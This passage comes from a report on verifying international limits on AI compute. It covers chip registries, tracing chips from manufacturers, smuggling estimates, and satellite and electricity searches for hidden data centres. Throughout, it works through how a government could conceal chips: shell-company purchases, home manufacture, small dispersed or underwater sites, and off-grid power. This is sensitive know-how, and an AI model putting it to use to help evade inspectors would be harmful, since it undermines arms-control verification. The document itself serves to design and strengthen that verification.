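Foreign inspectors who found unlisted chips would therefore have to work out whether the government had lied or hadn't known about them. Baker and colleagues suggest making governments responsible for reporting violations on their own territory, so that a failure to report would count as a sign of complicity. This makes sense for a government with a strong regulator but would be unfair to Malaysia, whose ministry can't yet name the importers. A dishonest government could also claim not to know. Nuclear safeguards avoid part of the problem because the IAEA's Board can act when the agency can't verify a country's accounts, whoever is to blame.

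### Books that balance

Suppose a state keeps a registry and starts the year with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. It imports 300,000 during the year and retires 50,000. The expected stock is:

**1,000,000 + 300,000 − 50,000 = 1,250,000**

Inspectors visit every data centre in the registry and count 1,250,000. Nothing is missing.

The government also has 60,000 H100-equivalents that it never entered in the registry. It bought 40,000 through intermediaries abroad and had 20,000 made at home, and it keeps them all out of the rooms where inspectors count chips.

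| H100-equivalents | In the registry | In the country |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Imports | 300,000 | 340,000 |
| Made at home | 0 | 20,000 |
| Retired | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Closing stock | 1,250,000 | 1,310,000 |

The registry balances because the hidden chips are missing from both the records and the inspectors' count, like the plutonium in the undeclared workshop. Repeating the count every week would not reveal them.

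Both sources of chips are plausible. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies compute governance, describes how smugglers send Nvidia chips to China through shell companies in countries that imported them legally. He says some shipments contain 10,000 chips, so four shipments of that size would supply the 40,000 if the chips were H100s. Those smugglers were evading American export controls rather than a registry, but a government could use the same kind of intermediary. Wasil and colleagues list domestic manufacture among the ways to avoid leaving a trail in customs data.

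The hidden chips are under 5% of the real stock, but they could do a lot. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ a second. If the chips managed 40% of that, the run would take:

**10²⁵ ÷ (60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 417,000 seconds, or about five days**

This assumes that the government can link all the chips together efficiently, which is harder if it scatters them. The government would also be well behind the leading companies, since Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. By their definition, though, any use of thousands of high-end chips for several months counts as large-scale. The new American export rule sets a much lower threshold. It limits computing for Chinese companies to 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance",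 the measure US export controls use. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, and the hidden stock is nearly 80 times that.

There is an agreed figure for how much plutonium matters, but not for how many chips do. Any figure for chips would also become outdated, because better chips and algorithms let a cheating government do more with the same number.

A government could hide just as much work on its declared chips. If inspectors could account for 95% of the work that the 1,250,000 declared chips did during the year, the remaining 5% would equal the output of 62,500 H100s running all year. A government that used both the hidden stock and this unexplained capacity would have about 122,500 H100-equivalents for forbidden work, or 9% of the country's total. The weakest-part rule leaves out this kind of combined cheating.

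### How chips differ from uranium

Inspectors can find uranium particles even after a clean-up, as they did at Iran's Kalaye Electric workshop. If a government emptied a data hall before a visit, inspectors might find racks, power lines and cooling equipment, but no residue showing what the chips had computed. They would also have nothing like the americium in North Korea's plutonium to date the work.

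Engineers could design chips to keep such a record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, which could be adapted for governance. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around built-in features until they are much more secure. A verifier could also re-run part of a declared training job to see whether it produces the declared model. This tests only the declared job, whereas a swipe sample can reveal undeclared work.

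A chip, like a centrifuge, can also be used for both permitted and forbidden work. To use its 60% enriched uranium in a typical weapon, Iran would first have to enrich it further, which takes equipment and time and might alert inspectors. A data centre can switch from running a chatbot to training a banned model by changing its software, and switch back before inspectors arrive.

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium powder, so measurement error can't explain a gap. If a registry lists 10,000 chips in a hall and inspectors find 9,990, ten are missing, and serial numbers would show which ones. An operator couldn't fill the gap with chips borrowed from another site, because their serial numbers wouldn't match the registry.

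Chip labels can be changed, and Grunewald says smugglers do this. But modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically, using a secret key stored inside. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not, so this protection depends on how well the chip resists tampering.

An identifier doesn't help find an unlisted chip, but few places can make advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen facilities that could make chips below 14 nanometres, the finest class, as of 2023. A government can mine its own uranium, as Iraq did, but most would have to buy advanced chips from a foreign manufacturer, which keeps its own sales records. In the example, those records might expose the 40,000 chips bought through intermediaries, but the 20,000 made at home would appear only in the records of a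 factory that the government controls.

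## Counting AI chips from manufacturers' records

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, and most governments control none of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. Three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working chip. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the finest circuits.

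Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors could count chips at the source and compare the total with what governments declare. This would be an independent check on a country that buys its chips abroad, much as exporters' reports are for uranium.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

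| Step | Who keeps the record | How chips can drop out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The chip factory, usually TSMC | The customer may be a front for someone else |
| Packaging | The packaging plant and the memory makers | A government may have plants of its own |
| Sale | The designer, such as Nvidia | The buyer is often a server assembler, not the final user |
| Resale | Assemblers, distributors, customs offices | Shell companies can send chips on to another country |
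| Installation | The data centre's operator | Chips may stay in storage or never arrive |
| Retirement | The last owner | The owner may record working chips as scrapped |

TSMC knows how many silicon wafers it has processed for each chip design. Some chips on every wafer are faulty, so the number of working chips is known only after testing and packaging. Memory deliveries provide a cross-check. If each chip uses eight stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 800,000 stacks for that design, there can't be more than 100,000 finished chips. Hiding some of them at this stage would require companies in two countries to falsify matching records. Epoch AI already estimates how much of the world's advanced processors, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026).

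The records get vaguer after the first sale. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and it doesn't know exactly where all of them end up. Its annual report calls its figures for indirect customers "an estimation based upon multiple factors", including purchase orders and internal sales data.

Manufacturers' records give a good total for the chips that entered the market. But resale, installation and retirement mostly happen in the country that holds the chips, so inspectors need customs offices, data centre operators or their own visits to find out where the chips went.

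### How far outsiders can count

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The total is in H100-equivalents rather than chips, since it matches Epoch's estimate of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Most of the breakdown is on Epoch's pages.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (millions) | Main evidence |
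|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | About 14.3 | Sellers' revenue, analysts' estimates, the buyers' spending |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | About 0.85 | Its filings on processors and electrical power |
| xAI, an AI developer | About 0.55 | The capacity of its two main data centres |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 | Sales of chips designed for China, estimates of Huawei's output |
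| Other and unknown owners | 3.36 | The remainder |

The figure for the first five companies is 71% of the total, the share that Epoch AI gives for them.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips Nvidia had sold by dividing revenue by average prices, rather than by tracing individual chips. It then used Nvidia's statements and analysts' estimates to divide the sales among buyers. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue from about 11% to about 13%, because the lower figure implied that Nvidia was getting a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget.

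The evidence for CoreWeave is better. The company told investors that it had 250,000 processors and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. In 2025 it published only the megawatts, so Epoch used them to estimate its number of processors and checked the estimate against the company's revenue. Renting out that many processors should have brought in about $4.9 billion, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

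According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, these estimates show who owns the chips but not who uses them or which country they are in. A separate Epoch database covers location, using customs records and estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, roughly twice China's share in the ownership data. This gap is not a measure of smuggling, because the two databases cover different periods and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips.

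The totals also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the American company Broadcom shipped chips it develops with Google that were equivalent to about 2 million H100s, equal to a tenth of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

Many chips are also in transit or in storage. A researcher at Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. A government with missing chips could claim that they had not yet been installed. Inspectors could compare its delay with the industry norm. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave was putting new processors into use within about five weeks by late 2025, so a delay of a year would need explaining.

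### The 40,000 and the 20,000

The government in the registry example declared imports of 300,000 H100-equivalents. It also secretly bought 40,000 through intermediaries abroad and had 20,000 made at home. Suppose manufacturers outside the country sold 2,000,000 that year and every other government keeps an honest registry.

| H100-equivalents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sold by foreign manufacturers | 2,000,000 |
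| Imports this government declared | 300,000 |
| Purchases registered in all other countries | 1,620,000 |
| Verified in transit or in sellers' warehouses | 40,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 40,000 |

The 40,000 missing chips now appear as a gap, although every entry in the government's registry still agrees with the inspectors' count. Serial numbers would identify the chips and their first buyers, which would lead inspectors to the intermediaries but not necessarily to the government behind them. Inspectors would need other countries to open company and customs records, and those records might lead only to a shell company that no longer exists.

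The 20,000 chips made at home are still missing from both sides of the comparison. Under the same assumptions, they could complete a 10²⁵-operation training run in about two weeks, compared with five days for all 60,000 hidden chips.

Published figures would also be too imprecise to reveal the 40,000 missing chips, which are 2% of the true total. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, so an outsider might put the year's sales anywhere between about 1.4 and 2.8 million. Finding the missing chips requires the manufacturers' records, with serial numbers, and no international body has the right to see those.

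### Evidence from smuggling

American export controls have already tested how well sellers can follow their chips, because they ban the sale of the most powerful ones to China. One of the largest suspected cases involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment at its sites and found about 86,000. The subtraction is the one inspectors use for plutonium:

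**136,000 received − 86,000 found = 50,000 missing**

The comparison did not depend on any government's registry, but it can't show where the missing processors went. Epoch's estimate allows that none reached China. Nvidia was also not a neutral inspector, because Megaspeed had bought $4.6 billion of its hardware. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's opaque ownership may have ties to China.

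In another case, US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server assembler, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. According to the indictment, the front company couldn't have stored or used what it bought, and brokers sent most of the servers to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. The allegations have yet to be proved in court. If they are true, a visit to the buyer's premises would have exposed the scheme, but the seller's records alone would have shown an ordinary sale. The accused also worked for one of the companies whose records a count would rely on.

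Epoch's list of known cases, nearly all of them allegations, comes to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch discounted some cases and then assumed how much smuggling goes undetected:

**total smuggled = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

If 150,000 of the chips in known cases really arrived, the total number smuggled would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect 10%. Epoch used a central value of about 25%, partly because roughly that share of tax evasion is detected. It made a second estimate from the number of black-market sellers in China and the amounts they handled.

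Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 11 times the hidden stock in the example. Most of these chips seem to have gone through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia, so many were probably among the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners.

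Other estimates are similar. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at about 452,000. This is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed part of the same model.

Customs records offer more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The larger figure came from China, which had little reason to hide the imports because selling these chips is legal there. If China had promised other governments that it would limit its chips, it would have a reason to change those figures or stop publishing them.

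### Chips made at home and chips already sold

The uncertainty about Huawei's output shows how hard it would be to find the 20,000 home-made chips. Huawei is China's main designer of AI chips, and Epoch has to estimate its output from analysts and media reports. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute. Even if a B300 were no more powerful than an H100, the gap between the low and high ends of that estimate would be nearly five times the hidden 20,000.

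Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but a government does not need as much as Nvidia produces to train one forbidden model.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is impossible today because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors would therefore probably know where to look, but they would need the government's permission to count the chips made there. Epoch says Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 without foreign memory, so foreign suppliers' records of memory sales may reveal chips that a national registry leaves out. A government could defeat this check by stockpiling memory or learning to make its own.

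A foreign manufacturer can also unknowingly supply a hidden programme. In June 2025 TSMC was under investigation over its part in making chips for Huawei, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). TSMC's records would count such chips correctly but could list the wrong customer.

Chips sold before an agreement begins are a separate problem, similar to the plutonium that North Korea had separated before inspectors arrived. Epoch's own data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and do not subtract retired chips. Rapid growth makes the old stock less important over time. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the share of all computing power sold before tracking began will be:

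**share after T years = 1 ÷ 2.5ᵀ**

Chips made before an agreement would fall to 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. But the old chips don't disappear, and a successful agreement might slow sales, which would keep their share high. Some would also fail over time, giving a government a believable excuse for missing ones. Inspectors would need to physically count existing chips early, while owners could still show where they were.

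### Asking a chip where it is

A seller could follow its chips after delivery if they could prove their location. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which servers around the world send a chip a question and time the reply. The chip signs its answer with its secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, the time limits how far away the chip can be:

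**maximum distance in km = 150 × response time in milliseconds**

If a chip registered in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds, it must be within 450 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but can make it look closer only by extracting its key and using it in a computer nearer the server.

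Real networks are slower than light, so a chip's response time gives only its rough location. This may make the system easier for governments to accept, since it would not give an adversary the address of a military data centre. The system also does not require inspectors to enter the country. But a chip must be switched on and connected to respond, and one that does not respond may be broken, in storage or in use on a closed network. Older chips would need an added processor, and a government would be very unlikely to build the feature into chips it was making in secret.

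Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could instead count chips in data centres now and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires less new technology but much more access.

The law is no further along than the engineering, and the Chip Security Act was still before the US Congress in early December 2026. CNAS has drafted a notification requirement for AI chips, which would also be added to the US export rules. Because both are US measures, the US government or US companies would control the information unless they agreed to share it.

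### Whom other governments would have to trust

Counting chips at the factory means trusting the companies that sell them and the governments that regulate those companies, instead of the government that holds the chips. Even the United States has relied on the importing country to report. According to Malaysia's trade minister, it was asking Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there (Fortune, 2025). In December 2026, Malaysia asked for an American list of buyers, which suggests that neither government had complete information.

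For a country such as China, the new reports would come from companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If Nvidia said it had sold 40,000 chips that reached China, China would find it very hard to prove that it didn't have them. It could object, as North Korea did in 1993, that an adversary was supplying the evidence. Inspectors could use serial numbers and customs papers to test part of the accusation, but only if they could see the original records.

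The problem is harder when the United States is the suspect, because it holds most of the world's AI computing power and its government could order Nvidia to keep a secret purchase out of the count. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so there may be no ordinary sale to an outside customer. Epoch infers Google's numbers largely from Broadcom's accounts and has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon.

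Taiwanese and South Korean records could still expose an American lie, because TSMC would have made more processors and the memory makers would have supplied more memory than the designers declared. Hiding this would require several companies and probably more than one government to cooperate, which is a real obstacle to cheating that a purely national registry lacks. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security, so China would have reason to doubt that they would report American cheating.

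International inspectors could reduce this dependence by watching the counts at factories and packaging plants, with staff from rival countries seeing the same records. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would have to let them in, and companies would have to reveal customers and production figures they normally keep secret. China would also have to admit them to its factories, or the chips made there would not be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

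## Searching for data centres a government has not declared

Manufacturers' records might show that 40,000 chips had gone missing, but not which building they were in, and the records would leave out any chips a government made for itself. Inspectors would still have to find the data centres. They can buy satellite images of a country without asking its government. Most other evidence requires the government's cooperation, because aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, electricity companies have to hand over records, and inspectors have to be allowed into buildings.

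### What shows from above

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which it has to remove. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. These are cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation connecting the site to the grid.

Analysts can count a data centre's cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which indicates how much power the chips can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied a capacity of about 210 megawatts, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Epoch AI's estimates for other sites were between 77% and 118% of the figures it had for comparison.

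Satellite images are best at showing construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares two sites with what their owners announced or had permission to build. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days before the announcement shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was nearing completion around August. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. Inspectors could not count on such a flight over a country that was hiding a data centre.

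The locations of these two sites were already known. The study warns that ordinary images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large centres can look too generic. Commercial images also start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering a country of a million square kilometres once would cost about $15 million or more.

Epoch AI gets around this by narrowing the area first. Its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and compared the buildings with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. A government with a secret data centre would try to keep such reports out of the newspapers.

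Thermal images might help by showing that a supposed warehouse is giving off heat, although other buildings, such as bakeries, do too. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, sales material from Satellite Vu, claims that the company's satellites can show when a site starts running, with each pixel covering 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal images to future research.

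### The size at which each signal fades

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre could be before each search method failed. They used equipment specifications, building statistics and earlier research to estimate what sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents would look like, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. They did not run a search themselves.

| Signal | 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 1,000 (1 MW) | 100 (0.1 MW) | What inspectors need |
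|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nothing from the host state |
| Images from aircraft or drones | The same features, in more detail | The same | The same | Access to its airspace |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load, like a factory's | A load like a cold store's | A load like that of many ordinary businesses | The electricity company's cooperation |
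| Vibration and sound | Possible confirmation of a suspected site | Weaker | Weaker still | Sensors close to the site |

Cooling towers make the largest data centres easier to spot. They are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers next to a small building is unusual. A 100-chip site needs only packaged air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

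Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The direct evidence is a test of Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

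Those four were the only smaller sites, so the test does not show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program would start to fail. The paper cautions that its threshold rests on this single analysis. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

A search also produces false alarms. If a country has 50,000 industrial buildings and the program wrongly flags 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 500 buildings, even if the program found every real data centre.

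Electricity records could shorten the list of candidate sites. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, whereas a data centre's load stays high and flat. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, though, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. Alongside its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. It also says that electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share them more easily.

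A government could power a hidden data centre without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate enough power in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a private power plant may stop looking suspicious if governments encourage ordinary data centres to build their own.

These limits matter more if an agreement covers small clusters. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as 16 American homes.

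### What Epoch AI's search measured

The best-known public search began with a list of 13 large American data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, or about 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the 15% to a later total of 20.2 million, but the same sites would make up about 12% of that total.

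Neither figure measures the chance of finding a hidden data centre. Epoch AI began with company announcements, news reports and existing databases, and prioritised the largest sites. Most of the remaining 85% was in places it had not yet studied, many of which their owners were not trying to hide. By 3 December 2026 its database covered 96 sites and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The increase came largely from adding more sites to the list, so it does not mean that a hidden site had become three times easier to find.

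To measure a true detection rate, someone would have to hide a known number of data centres and see how many the searchers found. Nobody has published such a test.

Epoch AI also warns that it may miss obscure sites and those under 100 megawatts, ten times the threshold above. Even some large data centres lack the main clue, which is obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard design has none but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. A government could copy this design to avoid attention, although Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips run hotter.

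### Hiding a site on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government is actively hiding its chips, inspectors could not rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal, but stress that their estimate is very uncertain. They also estimate that on the order of a million chips have no traceable owner, which loosely limits how large a hidden site could be.

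Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied one of the more exotic options, a 100,000-H100-equivalent cluster on the seabed drawing up to 200 megawatts. Seawater would carry away the heat, and the warming at the surface would be roughly:

**temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of the water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)**

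A site 100 metres wide that released 200 megawatts of heat into the sea would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming the water mixes to a depth of 10 metres and the current is 0.17 metres a second. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster, which would make the warming smaller. Underwater microphones would need to be within about 5 to 20 km of the site, which usually means inside the suspected state's territorial waters. They would mostly pick up the hum of electrical transformers, which wind farms and pumping stations also produce.

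Building the site would be much harder to hide, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Excavation can pass for mining, and nobody notices deliveries and staff arriving at a factory every day. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest listening for vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but a government could dampen them, and the sensors have to be nearby.

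Monitoring for new construction would miss a site finished before an agreement began. Archived images might still reveal how it was built, as they did for Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, has tried to estimate how much AI computing a government could hide in total. A reader quotes the result in a comment on *Plan A*, one of the group's 2026 posts. If China began a year before an agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The group's members disagreed about such projects and remain very uncertain, so the range is best read as a rough guess.

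### The 60,000 hidden chips

The government in the registry example has 60,000 undeclared H100-equivalents. At one kilowatt each, they would draw about 60 megawatts. Four of the largest sites in Epoch AI's current totals use 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 50 to 75 megawatts is a reasonable range.

The government can put them all in one building or spread them out. If inspectors have the same chance p of finding each of n sites, and finding one does not affect the others, then:

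**chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Nobody knows the real value of p. The table uses invented values that fall as the sites get smaller.

| Arrangement | Power per site | Assumed chance of finding each site | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 60,000 | 60 MW | 80% | 80% |
| 6 sites of 10,000 | 10 MW | 40% | 95% |
| 12 sites of 5,000 | 5 MW | 5% | 46% |

On these figures, the government would be making a mistake if it split the chips among six sites at the threshold, because inspectors would have six chances to find something. Splitting them among twelve works only because each site is so hard to find. If the chance of finding each small site were 13% instead of 5%, the government would be no better off than with a single large building.

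The assumption of independence would also fail if a government hid all its sites in the same way. Inspectors might then miss every site or, once they understood the method, find several at once. Finding one site would uncover only 5,000 chips, but it would prove that the registry was false. Separate sites training one model would also have to send each other some of the data that normally stays inside one building, where nobody outside can intercept it.

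The 20,000 chips made at home would need only four sites of 5,000 each, and the chance of finding at least one site would be about 19%.

More efficient chips make the problem worse, because a threshold stated in megawatts would let more computing through each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents using 237 megawatts and projects 904,000 using 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At the projected ratio, 10 megawatts could power about 23,000 H100-equivalents, and all 60,000 would need only 26 megawatts.

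### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A hidden data centre needs electricians, engineers, guards and people to deliver the chips. Any of them could tell an outsider things that images can't show, such as what the chips are computing and who gave the order. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials as ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists. Such people are an independent check if they can reach someone outside the government's control.

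*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay about AI companies rather than governments, points out that leaks become more likely as more people know a secret. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year. A secret shared by 2,000 people would have about an 86% chance of getting out that year, compared with about 10% for a secret shared by 100. Small sites are harder to see and fewer people know about them, so a government can hide them more easily. A source at a small site is also in more danger, because investigators have fewer suspects.

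A national whistleblower law is of little use to someone exposing the government that enforces it. The source needs a way to report abroad, and probably a safe place to live afterwards with their family. Hussein Kamel left Iraq in 1995, and his defection led the government to hand over its hidden files.

The organisation that receives the report also has to keep the source's name secret. If the confidential IAEA papers that Iran obtained had identified an informant, that person could have been killed. Interviews inside the country carry a similar risk, because the government knows whom inspectors have met even if it doesn't hear the conversation. Inspectors could lower the risk by interviewing many employees, so that no one stands out.

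Rewards attract both real informants and people who make up information. A reward can also cause inspectors to be suspected of spying, as the American one did in Iran.

Foreign intelligence agencies can combine such reports with intercepted messages and their own satellite images, but they choose what to pass on and when, as the IAEA found over Syria's reactor. An accused government can also object, as North Korea did, that an enemy supplied the evidence. Inspectors can best answer that objection when the agency's tip matches something they can check themselves, such as electricity records or a manufacturer's serial numbers.

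### From a lead to a finding

Suppose an image shows cooling towers beside a small building, and an electrician says the building contains 10,000 AI chips. The government replies that it is a cryptocurrency mine. Better pictures of the outside would not show who is right, and Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who is using a site even after studying it closely. Someone has to go inside, read the chips' serial numbers and compare them with the registry.

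A visit can also clear a suspected site, as one did in North Korea in September 1992. Without a right of entry, an honest government can remain under suspicion because inspectors may be unable to tell it from a dishonest one that claims to be honest.

Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and public reports to help most when inspectors can visit suspect sites. They also propose checking declared data centres for hidden rooms, which a search for unknown buildings would miss.

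Inspectors would have to be able to enter quickly, because chips leave no residue and a government with a few weeks' warning could empty the data hall. They might need to arrive within hours and watch the exits until they enter.

The agreement also has to specify which places and methods the right covers, or a government can claim, as Syria did, that military sites are exempt. Teague and colleagues think that underwater sonar surveys near a state's coast are so intrusive that the agreement must expressly permit them.

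If the agreement gives inspectors no right of entry, a government can turn them away without breaking any rule, and they have only their suspicion. A right of entry makes the refusal itself a breach that other members can act on, as the IAEA's Board did over North Korea in 1993, although they would still not know whether the building held 10,000 chips or none.

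## Should AI verification rest on national accounting at all?

Inspectors with a right of entry can test a government's declaration, but they don't have to start from it. Researchers who write about AI agreements have also suggested starting from chip factories' records, a few guarded buildings, a mix of monitoring devices and human sources, or rival governments that inspect each other.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that seven of eight proposals for international agreements include a registry of chip locations. Seven include on-site inspectors, six would track chips from production, and only one would gather chips into monitored buildings. The proposals differ mainly in how much inspectors would rely on each kind of evidence.

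### A national registry with inspectors above it

In the arrangement closest to nuclear safeguards, each government would list the chips on its territory and an international inspectorate would check the list. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues comes closest to this. It combines a chip registry, on-site inspectors, reports on computing use and licences for developers, but does not track production. It also goes beyond the nuclear model, for example by adding kill switches to hardware.

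The best argument for this arrangement is that only a government can search a warehouse, fine a cloud company or revoke a data centre's permit. An honest government would therefore catch many companies that lie. A list also lets foreign inspectors learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose 1% of the entries are false because the chip is not where the registry places it. If inspectors choose n entries at random:

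**chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − 0.99ⁿ**

Checking 300 entries gives a 95% chance, even if the registry lists more than a million chips. But in the registry example, inspectors could check every entry and still learn nothing about the 60,000 H100-equivalents the government never listed.

### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would track chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They expect advances in distributed training to let many separate data centres work as one, so a government could train a model without a building large enough to attract attention. The supply chain is also narrow enough to watch.

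Verifiers would first establish where each chip is. They could do this at the factory for a new chip, but would need the owner's report and a visit for an older one. Cameras or the chip's own location signal would then show whether it had moved. The government's records would therefore still matter for chips sold before the agreement, but much less for later ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can escape tracking, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

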